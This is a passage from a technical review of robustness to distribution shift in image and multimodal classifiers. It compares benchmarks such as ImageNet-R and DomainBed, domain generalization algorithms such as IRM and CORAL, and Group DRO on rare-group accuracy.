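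The selection explains most of the bend. It removed every image that the ResNet-50 classified correctly. Weaker networks tend to succeed on the same easy images, so they can solve almost none of those that remain. Stronger networks can solve some of them, and their scores rise quickly. Taori and colleagues therefore fit β in two pieces, one on each side of the bend. They compare this with Swag, a test of commonsense reasoning whose makers also filtered out the questions that existing models could answer. The best model scored 59% when Swag was published, and two months later a new language model, BERT, reached 86%.

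ImageNet-A thus partly measures how much a model differs from one old network. A low score does not show that the photographs are unusually hard, nor does rapid progress mean that models are getting better at handling natural shifts in general. Robustness methods had little effect on ImageNet-A scores.

### Do corruption scores predict robustness to natural shifts?

Some methods work very well on synthetic tests. A ResNet-50 trained on four of the ImageNet-C corruptions had an effective robustness of 13.3 points on ImageNet-C, but 0.05 points on ImageNetV2.

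Across the models, resistance to corruption or attack is a poor predictor of whether a model will do better than expected on newly collected photographs. For all the models outside the standard group, Taori and colleagues correlated effective robustness on synthetic shifts with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was r = 0.24 for the average over corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none.

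The correlations were higher for video. Robustness to corruptions correlated with robustness on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust (0.61) and YTBB-Robust (0.52). Robustness to attacks correlated strongly with robustness to changes between neighbouring frames (0.84 and 0.70), though adversarially trained models that were robust in this way usually also lost accuracy, as described above.

Some individual corruptions were also better predictors than the average. For instance, robustness to changes in brightness and in colour saturation had correlations of about 0.55 with robustness on ImageNetV2. But the two ResNet-50s trained on images with altered brightness or saturation had a ρ of about −0.3 on ImageNetV2, almost the same as a comparable network trained without the alteration. The saturation-trained network lost only 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12 for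 an ordinary network, but it still lost 18 points on video, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

Taori and colleagues also found that ResNet-50s trained on selected ImageNet-C corruptions generally became robust only to those corruptions. This makes it less surprising that such training fails to help with changes in how people take and select photographs.

### The counter-evidence from ImageNet-R

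Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, challenged this conclusion with new datasets. The best known is ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's creators had told annotators to choose only photographs, so a network trained on ImageNet is unfamiliar with such images. The shift is natural because the images have not been artificially modified.

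Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced an augmentation method, DeepAugment. It passes each training image through a network that outputs images, such as one built for compression or for increasing resolution. It disrupts that network as it runs, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs, or by altering the signals between layers. The output still shows the same object, but with strange textures and colours. The classifier trains on these images and the originals. An older method, AugMix, randomly combines simple operations, such as moving the image or reducing the number of colour levels.

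The table gives error rates in percent for ResNet-50 networks. The first column gives error rates on the ordinary ImageNet photographs of the ImageNet-R classes.

| Training | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Real blurry photos | French storefronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
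| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 51.7 | – |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 71.6 | – |

DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points and left the error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so better standard accuracy can't explain the gain. Adversarial training is another case where the size of the gap can be misleading. It narrowed the gap between the two errors from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because it raised the error on ordinary photographs more than it raised the error on ImageNet-R.

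The blurry photographs directly test whether results on simulated corruption hold for real corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 of them by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, but the gains were smaller. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the average error on ImageNet-C's simulated blurs by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but lowered the error on the real photographs by 7 points.

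The other new datasets gave the opposite result. One contains Google Street View images of storefronts, labeled by type of business. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on images from the United States, Mexico and Canada misclassified 27.2% of new images from those countries and 56.7% of images from France. AugMix lowered the French error by 1.3 points, and the other augmentation methods raised it. On a dataset of clothing photographs with changes in viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is visible, the methods improved results under shift only about as much as their in-distribution gains would predict.

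Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the difference to texture. Earlier research had found that ImageNet networks rely heavily on surface texture, and a cartoon or embroidery of an animal lacks the real animal's texture. DeepAugment distorts textures in training, so the network has to rely more on other features, such as shape. French storefronts differ in architecture and design, and distorting textures doesn't teach a network those differences.

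### The reply

Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own tests, and confirmed the result. With DeepAugment and AugMix together, ρ on ImageNet-R was 11.2 points for the large ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 for a ResNet-50. Some adversarially trained models also did well there. One with added denoising layers had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7, so its accuracy also improved in absolute terms, unlike that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table.

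The gain from DeepAugment did not extend to ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, ρ was 0.25 points for the ResNeXt-101 and −0.08 for the ResNet-50. The highest values on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points, came from models trained on far more data. Those results are hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies involved could tell how many drawings and paintings the training data contained. If it contained many, ImageNet-R was hardly a distribution shift for these models.

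Taori and colleagues also found that corruption robustness predicted robustness on ImageNet-R only weakly across all the non-standard models (r = 0.35). The correlation was 0.76 among models with a robustness method other than adversarial training, so for that group synthetic tests predicted robustness to this natural shift well.

The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues disproved the strong claim that methods developed on synthetic corruption can't help with any natural shift. But their results on storefronts and clothing support the weaker claim that no current method helps consistently, as they acknowledge. A developer who expects blur or unusual textures has good reason to try these augmentations, but a gain on ImageNet-C is not evidence that a model will work in another country.

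### Other influences on the scores

In a third study from 2020, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues evaluated 39 models with 23 robustness measures and tested how much information each measure adds to ImageNet accuracy. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 families a model belonged to, first from its ImageNet accuracy alone and then with further measures. Most measures added little. Those based on new images or video were more informative than those derived from ImageNet photographs, such as ImageNet-C.

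This criterion is indirect because a measure could matter a lot to users without helping to identify a model's family. The results could also differ for another collection of models. But the conclusion agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that many apparent differences in robustness are differences in general accuracy.

Djolonga and colleagues also found that part of the accuracy lost on natural shifts came from how images are cropped. Developers usually crop training images at random but take a fixed crop from the centre of test images, so objects differ in apparent size between training and testing. Testing at a higher resolution and briefly fine-tuning the network under the test conditions barely changed accuracy on ImageNet, but often raised it substantially on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

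The gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best resolution for each dataset after seeing the results, which a developer can't do without labelled data from the new distribution. Still, ImageNet-C would not have revealed the problem, because its images are already cropped to a fixed size and showing them at a higher resolution adds no information.

Djolonga and colleagues studied such factors separately by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varying the objects' size, position and angle. Larger networks with more pretraining data were less sensitive to all three. Across the study, model and data size mattered more than the other factors they examined, although substantial gaps remained.

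### Newer corruption benchmarks

Later researchers have tried to make artificial tests more realistic. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet classes under 14 changes. Eight are changes of style, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six are weather conditions, such as snow or fog. They trained a small add-on to the generator for each combination of class and change. Raising the add-on's weight makes the snow heavier or the style stronger, usually without altering the object's shape much. An automatic filter removes images that no longer show the right object, and human participants found that about 1% of the remaining images were wrong.

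Tests on more than 40 classifiers showed that the ranking of models can depend on how strong the change is. Under the painting style, one vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low strength but worse at high strength. Errors increased gradually as snow became heavier, but many appeared suddenly at a certain strength of the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have started to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. Robustness is usually reported as a single average over strengths and corruptions, which hides these differences.

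The training method made a considerable difference on these images. Dünkel and colleagues scored the increase in errors relative to AlexNet, as in ImageNet-C, so lower is better. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet images scored 0.926. A network of the same design scored 0.636 when it was first trained on ImageNet images without labels, using a method called DINO. DeiT3, a newer recipe for training with labels, scored 0.610. These results count against the idea that only more data can help. However, unlike effective robustness, this measure does not compare models of equal standard accuracy, so some of the improvement may reflect better networks in general.

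There is also some evidence that training on the generated pictures helps on real images. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on them improved its accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than 10%. But Dünkel and colleagues had modelled the eight style changes on ImageNet-R, so here too the developers knew what kind of shift to expect. They also compared a ResNet-50's accuracy on their generated weather pictures with its accuracy on OOD-CV, a dataset of real photographs taken in snow, rain and fog. It was less accurate on the real photographs, probably because they also differed in other ways, such as image quality and size.

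Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web image collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on them may score well on ImageNet-C because it has seen the corruptions in training. They also cite research by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, who found that some older augmentation methods meant to provide general robustness worked well only because the augmentations resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions.

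LAION-C uses six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other pictures, and another reduces it to bent vertical lines. The scores of the 58 models that Li and colleagues tested had nearly plateaued on ImageNet-C but differed widely on LAION-C. Surprisingly, the best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions, which suggests that their robustness does not come only from training on the test corruptions.

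The comparison somewhat favours the models because it sets the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people for each condition. It also covers only distorted images, and Li and colleagues made the distortions artificial so that no training set would contain them. Taori and colleagues found a weak link between corruption scores and performance on ImageNetV2, so there is little reason to assume that success on LAION-C carries over to natural shifts.

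To check that the distorted images were still recognizable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell by only 0.6 points from 99.8%.

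## Do algorithms built for unseen domains beat ordinary training?

Algorithms for domain generalization try to learn which changes a network should ignore by comparing several training domains, such as three hospitals, instead of relying on developers to choose. If the stain differs between those hospitals, it will probably differ at the next one too, so the network should not rely on it. In large comparisons, however, these algorithms have rarely done much better than ERM trained on data pooled from all the training domains. The main exceptions are some newer methods for combining video, sound and sensor data, and tasks where the right answer depends on the domain.

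### Matching features across domains

Most of these algorithms treat the network f as two parts. A featurizer φ turns an input x into a list of numbers (its features), and a classifier w predicts the label from them, so f(x) = w(φ(x)). Let R_d(f) be the average loss on training domain d. With E training domains of equal size, ERM minimizes (1/E) Σ_d R_d(f).

CORAL adds a penalty for differences between the domains' features. Apart from scaling constants, it minimizes

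(1/E) Σ_d R_d(f) + λ Σ_{d<d′} (‖μ_d − μ_d′‖² + ‖C_d − C_d′‖²)

Here μ_d and C_d are the mean and covariance matrix of the features in domain d, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) try to match the whole distribution of features. A second network g guesses which domain an example came from, using only φ(x). If L_dom is the loss of g on this task, the objective is

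min over φ, w; max over g: (1/E) Σ_d R_d(f) − λ L_dom(g, φ)

Training adjusts g to guess an example's domain more accurately from the features φ produces, while adjusting φ to make those guesses worse. If even the best possible g can do no better than chance, the features have the same distribution in every domain.

Both methods have a problem when a label is more common in some domains than in others. Suppose 10% of patches from one hospital contain tumour and 50% from another do. A feature that identified tumours perfectly would have different distributions at the two hospitals, so the penalty would discourage the network from using it. A variant called C-DANN avoids this by matching the feature distributions separately for each label.

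### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the features' distribution to vary, but requires their relation to the label to stay the same. It looks for features for which a single classifier is the best one in every training domain:

min over φ, w: (1/E) Σ_d R_d(w∘φ), such that w minimizes R_d(w′∘φ) over all classifiers w′, for every d

For example, if doctors at one clinic mark nearly every suspicious skin lesion with surgical ink before photographing it, and doctors at another mark only some, ink in a photograph is stronger evidence of cancer at the first clinic. No single classifier that uses the ink is then optimal at both clinics, so IRM should discard the ink.

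The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice developers minimize

(1/E) Σ_d [R_d(w∘φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_d(w∘φ)‖²]

The gradient ∇_w is zero when no small change to the classifier would lower the loss in that domain.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that invariant risk minimization can fail even with unlimited data from each training domain. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input mixes two kinds of features. The invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ_c and variance σ_c² in every domain. The environmental features z_e have mean yμ_d and variance σ_d², where μ_d and σ_d² depend on the domain. An ideal predictor would use only the invariant features.

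When the features and inputs have a linear relation, IRM finds this predictor if there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise its solution relies on environmental features. A short calculation shows why. Take a weighted sum p·z_e, where p has length 1. In domain d, the log-odds that y = +1, given this sum, are

2 (p·μ_d / σ_d²) (p·z_e) + constant

The sum looks invariant if p·μ_d / σ_d² has the same value in every training domain. This gives one linear equation per domain and one unknown per environmental feature, so a solution usually exists if there are at least as many features as domains. With three training hospitals and ten ways slides can vary, for example, some combination of the ten will predict tumour in the same way at all three, but it may not do so at a fourth. A predictor that uses only such combinations can have a lower training loss than the ideal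 predictor.

For nonlinear models such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a different result. There is always a predictor that almost minimizes the penalized objective and behaves like the ideal predictor on the training domains, but behaves like ERM on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different domain. If the relation between the environmental features and the label reverses in that domain, this predictor is almost always wrong there. Several later variants of IRM have the same weaknesses, including one that penalizes differences in risk between domains. The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, and whether training would produce one is an empirical question.

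### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight algorithms under the same conditions in DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets. Two consist of handwritten digits that the researchers coloured or rotated. In the other five, the domains are different photo collections, picture styles (such as photographs, cartoons and sketches) or camera-trap locations.

The suite included IRM, group DRO and the feature-matching methods CORAL, DANN, C-DANN and MMD. It also included Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG, which trains a model to generalize from some training domains to others. The researchers held each domain out of training in turn, tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate and λ), and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

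The table gives the average accuracy on the unseen domains, in percent, for three ways of choosing the hyperparameters.

| Algorithm | Validation on training domains | Validation on a left-out training domain | Validation on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
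| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than a point under any of the three. These figures come from the first version of the paper, released in July 2020. The 2021 conference version reached the same conclusion, according to a passage quoted in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Later papers often leave out the two datasets of digits, which lowers the averages. In one such comparison from 2023, ERM scores 64.2 and CORAL 64.5.

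Some differences on individual datasets were larger than the average differences, mostly in ERM's favour. With validation on the training domains, the largest gain over ERM on any dataset was 2.1 points, for MMD on the camera-trap photos. The largest loss was 7.5 points, for group DRO on DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in six styles.

ERM also beat the best results that earlier papers had reported for specialized algorithms on four of the datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with the earlier best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was because they used a larger network, stronger augmentation and more careful tuning, and, on the rotated digits, more training data. They do not rule out that the specialized algorithms could benefit from the same improvements, but when every algorithm had the same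 network, augmentation and tuning, the specialized ones had almost no advantage over ERM. They also asked whether these were the right datasets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons. Later critics have gone further and called many such benchmarks misspecified.

### Choosing a model without data from the target domain

Developers usually choose hyperparameters by measuring accuracy on held-out examples from the distribution they care about, but in domain generalization they have no such examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters, and every way of choosing them relies on some assumption about the unseen domain.

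Validation on held-out examples from the training domains assumes that the new domain is similar to them. This can defeat the purpose of a method like IRM, because a pattern that works in all the training domains raises the validation score even if it fails elsewhere. For example, the coloured digits have two classes, and the relation between colour and class changes between domains. With validation on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers chose the settings using the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM could learn to rely less on colour, but a developer without data from the test domain would not have known which settings to use.

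A developer can instead leave out each training domain in turn and measure accuracy on it. This assumes that the training domains and the new one come from the same wider population of domains. The method did worse in DomainBed, where ERM's average accuracy fell from 67.0 to 63.8. But about 2.5 of those 3.2 points come from the coloured digits, where leaving out a domain leaves only one to train on. The coloured digits also account for all of MMD's lead over ERM under this method.

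Validation on the test domain, often called oracle selection, is not a legitimate option for a real developer. The researchers included it to see how much accuracy better model selection might add, and limited each algorithm to 20 evaluations on the test domain.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, defended leaving out whole domains. Suppose there are E training domains with m examples each, drawn at random from a population of domains, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected loss on a new domain is at most

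training loss + 2𝓡_{mE} + 2𝓡_E + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2mE) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2E)

The 𝓡 terms measure how easily models of the chosen kind could fit random labels. The last term depends only on the number of domains, so collecting more examples from the same hospitals doesn't reduce it. With three domains and δ = 0.05, it is about 2.4, which makes the bound useless as a guarantee. Getting it below 0.1 would take roughly 1,700 domains. The bound still suggests that models for unseen domains should be simpler than models for familiar ones.

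Experiments with linear classifiers on fixed image features supported this. The best settings for unseen domains always used stronger regularization, which keeps a model simple, and validation on left-out domains tended to find such settings. On the camera-trap photos, it gave 45.4% accuracy, compared with 38.8% for validation on the training domains. On PACS, the figures were 74.3% and 70.6%, but on some other datasets there was almost no difference. Li and colleagues think DomainBed found the opposite because 20 random trials are too few to tune a deep network accurately.

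Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran 410,400 experiments on recognizing activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. None of twelve alternative objectives significantly beat ordinary training (ERM) on average, either on new datasets or on new positions of the phone on the body. Combining an objective with pretraining and a modified architecture did better, and the best combinations gained 2.9 points on new datasets and 4.9 on new positions. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers ranked 260 combinations by accuracy on the test domains.

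They also compared two saved versions of each network from the same training run, the one that scored best on the training domains and the one that scored best on the test domain. For the leading pipelines that changed all three components, choosing by training-domain score achieved 53% of the available gain on new datasets and 26% on new positions. The available gain is probably overestimated, because the top score among about 100 saved versions is partly luck. But the gap is large enough to suggest that training often produces a better model than the one a developer would choose.

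Researchers also gradually learn about a benchmark's test domains by using it repeatedly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore calls benchmarking domain generalization contradictory, while accepting that researchers must measure progress somehow. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several unseen domains at once, because settings that happen to suit one domain are less likely to suit them all. On two datasets, the advantage of oracle selection shrank as the number of test domains increased.

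### Results on WILDS

Koh and colleagues gave the algorithms better conditions. Most of their datasets have many more domains than those in DomainBed, and they chose hyperparameters on domains that were in neither the training data nor the test data. For the camera-trap photos, for instance, the validation images came from a third set of cameras. They found that this generally worked at least as well as validation on the training domains.

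The table compares ERM with three algorithms on nine of the ten datasets, using the same measures as before. Higher is better.

| Task | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Camera-trap photos | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Properties of molecules | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
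| Wheat heads | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| Land use | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Program code | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

CORAL's 1.8-point gain on the camera-trap photos is the only improvement in the table. All three algorithms helped on the tenth dataset, toxic comments, where the task is instead to protect groups that are rare in the training data.

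The differences on the tumour patches are uncertain, because results varied by 6 to 8 points (one standard deviation) between runs of the same algorithm. IRM's shortfalls on the animals, cells and molecules are much too large for such variation to explain. A shortage of domains is also unlikely to explain them, since the molecule dataset, for example, has about 120,000 domains (one for each molecular structure), though many contain few examples. Koh and colleagues hoped that new algorithms would make better use of so many domains.

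### ERM++ and better ordinary training

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, improved on ERM by keeping its objective but tuning parts of ordinary training that DomainBed had left fixed. They trained each network until its validation accuracy stopped rising, then trained it again for the same length of time on all the data, including the validation examples. They also started from better pretrained weights, trained the new final layer alone before changing the rest of the network, and averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

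Several of these changes keep the network close to its pretrained state. This can help when the pretraining data resembles the unseen domain more than the training domains do. For example, a network pretrained on photographs and then fine-tuned on sketches can forget much of what it learned about photographs and do badly when tested on them.

On five DomainBed datasets, ERM++ raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 64.2% to 68.9%. CORAL scored 64.5%, and MIRO with SWAD, the best earlier combination of methods, scored 68.1%. MIRO with SWAD also averages weights and keeps the features close to the pretrained ones, and it beat ERM++ on two of the five datasets. So some changes to training help on unseen domains, but the most successful ones in this comparison don't try to make features invariant across domains.

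For a vision transformer, the gain was much larger, from 61.1% to 78.6%. Much of this probably reflects a weak baseline, since the transformer trained with plain ERM did worse than the smaller ResNet-50. Better pretraining also contributed, because ERM++ started the transformer from the weights of DINOv2, a model pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images. Teterwak and colleagues show how much good practice can achieve, but their comparison does not hold the pretraining data constant.

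### MMDG-Bench and the word "marginal"

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Using their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, they compared ERM with eight specialized methods on six datasets. They trained 7,402 networks and chose hyperparameters on the training domains. They concluded that the specialized methods give only "marginal" improvements over ERM.

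Their results support this for only some tasks. The table shows percent accuracy for networks trained on several domains, with video and sound for the two action datasets. The last column shows what share of the gap the best specialized method closed between ERM and a model trained on the target domain.

| Task | Unseen domain | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
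| Sentiment of speakers in videos | Another dataset, sometimes in another language | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 | 10% |
| Actions | Humans, animals or cartoons | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 | 8% |
| Actions in kitchens | Another kitchen | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 | 45% |
| Motor faults | Another operating speed | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 | 28% |

The 8.3-point gain on motor faults is more than marginal, as is closing almost half the gap in the kitchens. Picking the best method in each row is slightly unfair, because a developer would not know in advance which method that would be. For example, MBCD came first on the kitchens but did worse than ERM on motor faults and sentiment. However, MOOSA and CMRF both had higher average accuracy than ERM on all four tasks. MOOSA trains the network on additional tasks, such as translating between its different kinds of input.

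The description of the gains as "marginal" is better supported when transformers replace the original video and sound networks. In that test, MOOSA fell about one point below ERM on both action datasets, and the best of the four specialized methods beat ERM by 0.7 points on the kitchen dataset and 1.5 on the other. Dong and colleagues did not repeat the motor experiment with transformers. With the original networks, JAT, which like DANN trains features so that a second network can't identify the domain, gained 1.0 point on motor faults and 3.2 on the kitchen dataset.

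Adding training domains helped more than changing the algorithm. With ERM, adding a second kitchen to the training data raised accuracy on an unseen kitchen from 51.3% to 59.8%. For motors, going from one operating speed to three raised accuracy from 42.6% to 69.9%. These comparisons do not show whether the gains came from the variety of the added data or from its amount. Even the best result on motors was more than 20 points below that of a model trained on the target speed, so the task is solvable but the algorithms still fall far short.

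### When knowledge of the domain helps

Zhu and colleagues offer a theory of why pooled ERM is hard to beat. Let M be some information about the domain, such as a description of its pictures' style. The best possible classifier without this information and the best one with it are

f_pool(x) = the label k with the highest P(Y = k | X = x)

f_informed(x, m) = the label k with the highest P(Y = k | X = x, M = m)

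If the same classifier is optimal in every domain, knowing the domain can't lower the smallest achievable error. That condition plausibly holds for most of DomainBed, since a picture of a dog shows a dog whether it is a photograph or a sketch.

However, knowing M can lower the smallest achievable error when P(y|x) varies between domains, a form of concept shift that Zhu and colleagues call posterior drift. The reduction is at least γε/2 if, for every input and every value m of M, the most likely label is at least γ more probable than the next, and if two independent draws of M for the same input lead to different best labels with probability at least ε.

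For example, two equally common types of reader might prefer different labels for 40% of sentences. Each reader gives the label typical of their type 90% of the time and the other label 10% of the time, so γ is 0.8. Two random readers are of different types half the time, so ε is 0.2 and the guaranteed improvement is 8 percentage points. The actual improvement is 16 points, because on the disputed sentences a classifier that doesn't know the reader's type is wrong 50% of the time instead of 10%.

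To test this, the researchers gave a network the domain information as an additional input. On a dataset in which people often disagreed about the sentiment of a sentence, pooled ERM predicted an individual's label correctly 49.1% of the time. CORAL, IRM and group DRO did no better because they use the domains in training but make predictions from the sentence alone. Adding the person's demographic profile as an input raised accuracy to 90.5%. This is a surprisingly large gain from facts such as age and the region where someone grew up, and detailed profiles may work partly by identifying individuals.

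The other gains were small. On the WILDS product reviews, adding other reviews by the same person raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. On PACS, where the theory predicts little benefit, adding a description of the picture's style raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points for small models and 0 to 0.8 points for large ones.

The theory explains why information about the domain often adds little, but not why ERM does badly on unseen domains. Its result for a shared optimal classifier is about the lowest achievable error, and ERM's error may be much higher. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web, recognized the actions of humans, animals and cartoons in MMDG-Bench with 91.1% accuracy, without training on that dataset. So a single classifier can do well in all three domains, yet ERM reached only 68.9%.

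To use domain information, developers must also obtain it for each new domain. A hospital could easily record which scanner it uses, but this would help only if the training data showed how the scanner affects the right prediction. For the product reviews, the network needed 20 unlabelled reviews from each new customer, so the approach is closer to domain adaptation than to a training-time robustness method.

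## Can training protect groups that are rare in the data?

Training can protect rare groups if developers know which groups are at risk and the training data contain examples of them. Changes to training have helped most with subpopulation shift. In several experiments, they raised worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points and lowered average accuracy by only a few. Much of the gain seems to come from balancing the data between groups, which doesn't require a special algorithm.

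### Waterbirds

To study the problem, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto pictures of water or forest, and trained networks to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background:

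| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

The background is spuriously correlated with the kind of bird. A classifier that used only the background would be right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, but wrong for every image in the two small groups. Its accuracy would fall to 50% on images where each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. The smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, hardly affects average accuracy, since a model could misclassify all of them and still score 98.8% if it classified every other image correctly.

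A ResNet-50 trained with ERM classified 97.3% of new images correctly when the groups were weighted as in the training data, but only 60.0% of images in the group where it was least accurate.

Sagawa and colleagues found similar failures on two existing datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" usually accompany contradictions, so models do badly on pairs that contain these words but no contradiction. Worst-group accuracy with ERM was 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI.

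### How Group DRO works

ERM minimizes the average loss, in which the 56 waterbirds on land have a combined weight of 1.2%. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over f: max over g: R̂_g(f), where R̂_g(f) = (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If only the groups' proportions change, a model's expected loss is still a weighted average of its group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model with a low loss on every group will therefore have a low expected loss whatever the proportions, but its loss could still rise if the data within a group changes or a new group appears.

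Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked out the group with the worst average loss at each step, was sometimes unstable. Their version gives each group a weight q_g and adjusts the weights gradually. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, and an example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ(f(x), y)), where η_q is a small step size. The higher the loss, the more the weight grows.
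3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network to lower the loss on the example, with a step proportional to q_g.

Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, η_q is 0.1 and the chosen example has a loss of 2. Step 2 multiplies its group's weight by about 1.22. After step 3, that group has a weight of 0.289 and the others have 0.237 each. A group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight, so training concentrates on it. The algorithm needs a group label for every training example, but the finished model doesn't need one for a new input.

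### Why it needs strong regularization

With the usual training settings, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but made almost no difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The networks trained with ERM were large enough to classify at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly, so Group DRO had almost no training loss left to reduce. These networks still did poorly on new examples from the rare groups.

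Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by penalizing large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual. A network that can't fit everything can fit some groups better only by fitting others worse, and with ERM the rare groups are fitted worse. With the heavy penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for Group DRO. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group, made training concentrate more on small groups, which are easier to overfit. This raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

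The comparison under the heavy penalty exaggerates the benefit of Group DRO, because the penalty made ERM much worse. The next table shows each method's worst-group accuracy in percent at its best settings, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling from each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
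| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

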